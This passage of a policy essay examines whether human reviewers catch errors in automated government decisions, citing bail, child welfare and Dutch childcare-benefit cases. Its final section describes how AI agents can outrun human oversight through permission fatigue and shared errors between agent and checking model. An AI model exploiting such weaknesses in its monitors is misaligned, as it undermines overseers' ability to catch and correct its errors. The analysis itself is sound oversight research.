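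Huq tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. He wants audits or an ombudsman to enforce this, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. He thinks that when a machine gets a case wrong, the main question is whether the system was flawed. He compares this to criminal trials, where requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt means accepting that courts will convict some innocent people.

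Huq is right that audits find faults that hearings miss, as Michigan's review of fraud findings did. But a background check that confuses one person in 10,000 with somebody else might pass any reasonable audit and still cause Catherine Taylor to lose her housing. Accepting beforehand that a system will make some mistakes is also different from refusing to correct one that somebody has pointed out. Huq can reply that American constitutional law is less clear about this than most people suppose, since the Supreme Court has not decided whether proven innocence alone entitles a convicted person to relief. But that seems a better reason to worry about the law on convictions than to follow it in housing offices.

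An agency could also let software decide first, give anyone who asks a hearing with an official who can change the result, and audit the whole system. People who dislike explaining themselves to strangers would not have to do so. This would cost more than audits alone, and Huq's concern about who asks for a hearing would remain.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Whoever exercises public power over a person should have to explain how they used it and correct any misuse. A program cannot take on that duty, since nobody can discipline it or vote it out of office. An official can fairly be held responsible only for results she could have changed. So if someone must be responsible for every result, an official must have the power to change any of them.

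This argument does not establish that the caseworker should be the one accountable, since a minister or agency head could answer for everything the software does. Sales suggests that courts could hold an authority responsible for the decisions of the software it chose, on the old principle that whoever sets a cause in motion is responsible for its effects. He also reports recommendations that every decision, automated or not, should have a named official accountable for it.

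Naming a caseworker can do harm if she has little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame the human in an automated system for something she could barely influence. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish is quoted in The Observer. The newspaper's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber test car.

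A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens.

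Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has to approve 300 results a day and can see only what the software shows her. If 40 of them later turn out to be absurd, the agency can show that she signed off on every one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) notes that an official can remain formally responsible while the software changes what she pays attention to and how confident she feels. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human oversight can also lend legitimacy to faulty software, because the presence of a person reassures the public even if she cannot do what the policy expects of her.

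Elish's objection is decisive against an override that officials cannot use in practice, but it does not rule out a usable one, as long as the agency divides the blame according to what each person controlled. The caseworker should answer for whether she acted sensibly on what she knew, the designers for the definitions they chose, and the head of the agency for how many files each caseworker has to approve. An agency that cannot give its caseworkers the time and information to disagree would do better to admit that the software decides, and name the senior official who answers for it.

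### Inconsistency, bias, cost and pressure

One objection to overrides, whatever their purpose, is that results start to depend on which official a person gets. The best-known evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by the American law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. The study covered US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If the two had similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 applicants. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in 37%.

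These judges were deciding cases themselves, not overriding software, so the study doesn't show what an override would do to a consistent system. The US federal sentencing guidelines are a closer comparison because they work like a simple algorithm, giving judges a range of sentences based mainly on the offence and the offender's record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which in effect gave judges an override. Huq reports that differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities.

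This is strong evidence against a general power to depart from a formula. It is weaker evidence against an override that requires an official to name a fact the formula lacked, because others can check that reason. An agency could also compare how often its officials override. If one assessor raises the funding level of 5% of her clients and a colleague with similar clients raises 60%, someone should read both sets of files.

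Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, makes the broader case for automation. Much of administrative law exists to control officials who might misuse their discretion, and he thinks that well-designed software could reduce that risk. A program has no interests of its own, nobody can bribe it, and adjusting a model to reduce bias is easier than retraining thousands of people. He points to an American disability benefits office where some judges approved fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%.

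Coglianese also thinks that agencies can satisfy the duty to give reasons without explaining each result in detail. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. This comparison works for software that measures something people can check in another way, but it is weaker for a tool that decides how much care a person needs, because there is no independent measurement to check the result against.

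American legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. Calo and Citron ask why a legislature shouldn't simply hire the vendor if an agency only runs the vendor's software and cannot explain or adjust the results. They do want agencies to adopt technology where it adds to the agencies' expertise.

Even Coglianese worries that, under automation, people facing serious decisions will find nobody to listen to them. He suggests a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. This would reduce accuracy less than a bad override would. But an Australian aged care assessor can already sympathise with someone whose funding level she thinks is wrong, and her sympathy does not fund any more help.

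Cost is a simpler objection. If an official spends half an hour on each of 100,000 cases, the agency needs about 30 full-time staff to review them. Reconsidering only the 1% of results that somebody questions would take 500 hours. The agency could spend the difference on audits, software repairs or benefits. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that at some point a further safeguard costs much more than it is worth to the people it protects.

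Officials with discretion also come under pressure. A local politician may ask a favour for a constituent, or a manager may want fewer expensive decisions. Software removes some opportunities for this pressure, but managers can put pressure on its designers instead. When US immigration officials stopped their program from recommending release, the change affected every case it assessed. If hundreds of officers had been deciding for themselves, the officials would have had to persuade or threaten them to get the same effect, and some might have refused.

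### People at every stage

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the hardest case for the hope that human judgement will stop absurd results. Parents using registered childcare could get an allowance from the tax authority. This allowance was separate from child benefit, which was largely automated. Parents received the money in advance, paid part of the bill themselves, and had to prove their costs afterwards. For years, if they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority demanded back the entire allowance.

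Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, of which the allowance covered €9,000, and the parents could prove only €800 of their €1,000 share. If the allowance had been reduced in proportion to the proven costs, they would have repaid €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the full €9,000. Real families received demands for tens of thousands of euros, often covering several years.

A learned model played a part by scoring applications for risk, using whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one factor, and sending high-scoring cases to officials. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why a case had scored high. Tens of thousands of families suffered even though officials examined the files and issued the demands, and parents could object to the agency and then go to court.

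Officials were under political pressure. Members of parliament had demanded tougher enforcement after Dutch journalists revealed in 2013 that gangs were using people from Bulgaria to claim allowances fraudulently. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the agency, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families the same year, but the all-or-nothing rule stayed in place.

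For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld demands for full repayment because it thought the statute required them. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that the agency could take the circumstances into account and reclaim only part of the money. If that reading is right, the agency had always had the power to avoid the absurd demands. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

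Opponents of overrides can fairly say that adding people to the process did not protect anyone here. But removing those people would not have helped the families, because software applying the same rule would have sent the same demands. More accurate software would not have helped either, because the model chose whom to investigate but did not set how much they had to repay.

The scandal weakens the argument from error correction most. That argument depends on people and software failing in different cases, but Dutch officials and judges shared the reading of the law that produced the demands, so their d was close to zero when a small shortfall led to a demand for full repayment. The scandal also weakens the argument from fair process, since parents could get a hearing, but the judges wrongly believed they had no power to help.

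Aristotle's argument holds up better, because the officials had no clear authority to depart from a rule when its results defeated the purpose of the allowance. Parliament gave them that authority in 2020 by adding a hardship clause to the law on allowances. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses for automated agencies 18 years earlier.

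## Whether human reviewers catch the software's errors

The authority to depart from a rule helps a claimant only if an official notices that the result should not stand. Researchers have tested how well people notice software's errors for almost three decades, first in mock cockpits and later in courts and child welfare offices, and most of their findings are discouraging. But many of the studies concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will miss his court date, which nobody can check when the decision is made, whereas a Robodebt reviewer could have checked the debt against a payslip.

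### Missed alerts and wrong alerts

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error when they act on a wrong alert despite having evidence against it. A caseworker makes a commission error if she follows the program and stops payments to the mother at the hospital bedside, even though the hospital's letter is in the file.

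*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which volunteers carried out a simulated flight and had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right. The volunteers without the computer monitored the gauges better. Those with it missed events that it did not report, and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate gauges contradicted them.

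That experiment is old and used an artificial task, but later work found the same problem among specialists. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists significantly less accurate, regardless of experience. Training in which people see the software fail can reduce automation bias, but Green concludes from the research that training cannot eliminate it.

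Some people make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and distrust even reliable software after seeing it get something wrong. Either way, how much people trust the software is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular case.

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether people catch software's errors. They asked people recruited online to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict how risky it would be to release them before trial. Seeing a risk score improved the participants' predictions, but they would have done better by copying the score. They could not tell when it was reliable, and they used it in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the written profiles lacked the kind of facts a judge might learn in court.

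### Bail judges

Professional judges had much the same trouble. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. The judges worked in one US city, and the data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Such judges are hard to evaluate, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss his court date, so there is little evidence of whether jailing him was a mistake. The three economists developed statistical methods to get around this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance.

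Reversing an algorithm's recommendations at random creates more errors than it corrects if the algorithm is usually right. For example, if an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 of every 100 defendants, a judge who reversed 100 of its recommendations at random would, on average, correct 20 errors and create 80.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. This fits the broken-leg case, where the person overriding the formula can name a fact it misses. An average for all officials can therefore hide a few who are very good at overriding. However, the study covers only one city, and judges may properly consider more than a defendant's future conduct.

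An algorithm can also influence judges by changing the consequences they face for a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that judges take less of the blame when a defendant they released on the software's advice reoffends.

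Public scrutiny did not make judges better at using algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

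### People and AI together

A reviewer is worth having, as far as accuracy goes, only if the person and the software together do better than the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

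g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. When the comparison was with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the average g was −0.23, so the combination was usually somewhat worse. It did better than either alone when people were the stronger party, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is awkward for oversight, since an agency often buys software because it expects the software to outperform its staff.

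Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average would be at about the 36th percentile of the better party's results.

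The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The experiments also differed greatly from one another, so the average is a poor guide to any single office. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the three authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes rule-based software and simple predictive models, so it covers nothing like Robodebt.

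Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled separate parts of the task. The pattern may not be causal, but it suggests that officials could be more useful if they didn't review the whole result. An official could instead check whether the record matches the claimant's circumstances and leave the arithmetic to the program.

### Whose errors people let through

Officials may also trust software selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs that it might be wrong. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype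 about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

This selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the improvement might fade as officials forget the scandal. Officials who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may also still fail to check either one properly.

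Selective trust is a particular problem for overrides, because a reviewer may correct an error about someone like herself but miss the same error about someone different. The Dutch grant officials would have been unlikely to question a program whose output matched their view of girls.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI. One AI system discriminated, and the other was programmed to be fair. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not remove it.

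These professionals largely ignored the software's advice, according to an earlier note from EU Policy Lab (2024). They relied on their own biases instead, and some said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Discrimination is also difficult to see in a single file, since the file of a woman the software wrongly rejected may look much like that of a man it rightly rejected.

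### When the scores in Pittsburgh were wrong

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a computer fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 the county gave hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that a child will later need to leave home or that someone will call about the child again. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for leaving home is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

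For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so some of the scores on the screen were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. The data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding calls that staff were legally required to investigate.

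Staff had compensated for many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The findings support those choices, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low and for only 15% of the others.

The staff were worse at catching false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but many were probably investigated because of a database error. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged staff from dropping these calls.

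De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The last advantage will disappear as new staff join. The study is retrospective, so it cannot show which of the three factors mattered, and its "correct" score is itself only a forecast.

Staff seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. The tool showed them a score but none of the facts used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the false zeros if the screen had displayed them, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

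### Are glaring errors easier to catch?

A reviewer will presumably catch an absurd result more often than a silent error, and the Allegheny study partly supports this. Families who should have had the mandatory mark were investigated at about the same rate however low their displayed score was, even when the score for leaving home was more than 12 points too low. Staff therefore corrected large errors at least as fully as small ones. However, the study measures how far the displayed score was from the correct one, not whether anyone would have found it absurd.

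Other evidence is less reassuring. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, even though an officer could have compared the two faces. The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study of cases where people had miscalculated the recommended sentences for violent offences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

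None of these studies sorted errors by how obvious they would be to a competent person who knew the case. A better experiment would give officials realistic files containing errors that other experts had graded from subtle to absurd. It would also have to vary how much the officials knew about the claimant's situation.

Suppose the common-sense view is right. Say the software makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them glaring, and reviewers catch 80% of the glaring errors and 5% of the silent ones. They would catch 80 glaring errors and 45 silent ones, and miss the other 875. A manager who read the corrections would find that nearly two-thirds concerned absurd results, and might well conclude that the reviewers were doing an excellent job.

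### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so adding a token reviewer could be enough to avoid the restriction. The others call for officials to have discretion, or for oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that evidence from experiments, courts and police forces undermines all these policies, because people are bad at deciding when to depart from an algorithm.

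He then argues that these policies do harm as well as failing to help. An agency that doubts its software is accurate, or knows that it ignores something important, should repair the software or stop using it. Adding a reviewer instead makes the software look acceptable without fixing it. The agency can praise the software for being better than people and, when someone complains, point to the person who checks it.

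Green's best example is a 2016 judgment by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, a better safeguard than a judge's discretion is needed.

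He would have agencies justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out. For the rest, the agency would publish a report on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software proves in tests. Software could decide mostly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If neither is true, only people should decide. If only one is true, people would decide by default, and software would help only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

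Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted human reviewers would have to show that they worked. It would test the reviewing process first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, then with the officials who would do the job, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green cites as a model Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

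Requiring evidence before approval would probably have stopped Robodebt, since the department could not have honestly shown that averaging gave the right debts. This requirement protects against systematic error much better than a caseworker with 300 results to approve. But approval covers only the kinds of cases that somebody has thought of, and an approved system will still encounter cases like that of the mother at the hospital bedside. The software repair that Green recommends would come too late to help her.

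Green's evidence also comes mostly from people who were free to disagree with any score, so it is less informative about overrides that require the official to name a fact the software lacked. Nobody has shown that this narrower power works either. By Green's own standard, an agency should test it before adopting it.

Public approval can also give a bad system the false respectability that Green objects to. Members of the Dutch parliament had demanded the tough enforcement that ruined families, and Australia's Parliament passed the aged care law that prevents assessors from changing a result. Green does not want to remove people altogether, and his proposal is compatible with letting them override individual decisions. The disagreement is about whether an agency may use the promise of overrides to justify installing software that it could not otherwise defend.

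### Better checking and its price

An agency can reduce automation bias by having officials reach their own decisions before they see the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and the EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage it. But officials then have to do the whole job, so the agency loses most of the time the software was supposed to save. The agency could limit the method to one case in 20, or to decisions that would leave someone without care or income.

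Reviewers also lose concentration when errors are rare. If software is wrong in one case out of 1,000 and an official checks 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every four working weeks. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and immediately telling the screener whether she spotted them. A benefits office could plant files with known errors in the same way.

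Planting files with known errors keeps reviewers attentive and lets the office measure how many errors they catch. If an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%, so the office needs more than 20 files before it judges her. It should plant correct results too, to learn how often she changes them by mistake. Someone has to write convincing files and make sure that no invented decision reaches a real person. If all the planted errors are absurd, the staff will get practice only at catching absurd ones.

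Written reasons let a colleague check an override. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that the person or program making an important choice should record what would have changed it. A caseworker might write that she kept a payment going because a letter shows the child is in hospital, and that she would have stopped it if the child had moved in with his father. Another official can check this reason by telephoning the hospital, but could not check one as vague as "Payment appropriate in the circumstances".

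Lumbroso contrasts this with felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' departures from a risk score followed a racial pattern. The judges did not have to record their reasons in each case in a form others could assess, so the pattern came to light only in a later statistical study. However, requiring officials to write reasons only when they disagree with the software makes agreeing the easier choice. An office could reduce the pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials agreed.

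The software's own explanations help reviewers less reliably. In research that Lumbroso describes, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could see an inconsistency. A link to the payslip may therefore help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph about how the program calculated the debt.

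Lower caseloads are the most obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. An official who approves 300 results in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. Giving her seven minutes for each would take five times as many staff. More time alone may not be enough. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the system was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were small and explored what reviewers need, so they cannot show which approach catches the most errors.

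Overrides are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If software gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would correct every error and agree with the software in the other 95% of cases. A reviewer who reversed 5% of its answers at random would have the same agreement rate but would nearly double the errors, to about 9.5% of cases.

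An agency that sets a target for how often officials disagree with the software, as some guidance comes close to doing, may therefore get more bad overrides. It needs to re-examine samples of each official's overrides and agreements. If its staff resemble the bail judges, a few of them will be much better than the software at difficult cases. The agency could send such cases to these officials if it has checked enough decisions to identify them.

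### Agents that outrun their reviewers

These measures depend on a reviewer being able to read what the software produces. An AI agent, which uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, may produce far too much for anyone to review. It might search several databases, read the letters in a file, choose which rules apply and draft a decision. If it took 40 steps and got each one right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of its cases would contain at least one mistake. An official who spent half a minute on each step could check 21 cases in a seven-hour day.

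In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken human review by asking for permission so often that users tire of the requests and stop reading them. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of this evidence comes from programmers, including their own accounts of their work, but a benefits official with less technical knowledge and a longer queue of cases seems at least as likely to take such shortcuts.

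Agencies could have a second AI model check the first one's work and send only the doubtful cases to a person. Lumbroso notes that a second model increasingly vets the requests that coding agents make. But a second model may make the same errors as the first, a danger that Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their own automated analysis. If both models rely on a record that wrongly says a child has left home, no official will see the case.

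Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately slowing agents down at important points, rotating the people who supervise them and training those people to recognise their own fatigue. They also worry that people who only supervise will forget how to do the work, and that newcomers will never learn it. An agency could guard against this by reserving some ordinary claims for officials to decide entirely without the agent. These claims would take longer, but the officials would keep their skills, and the agency would have independent decisions to compare with the agent's.
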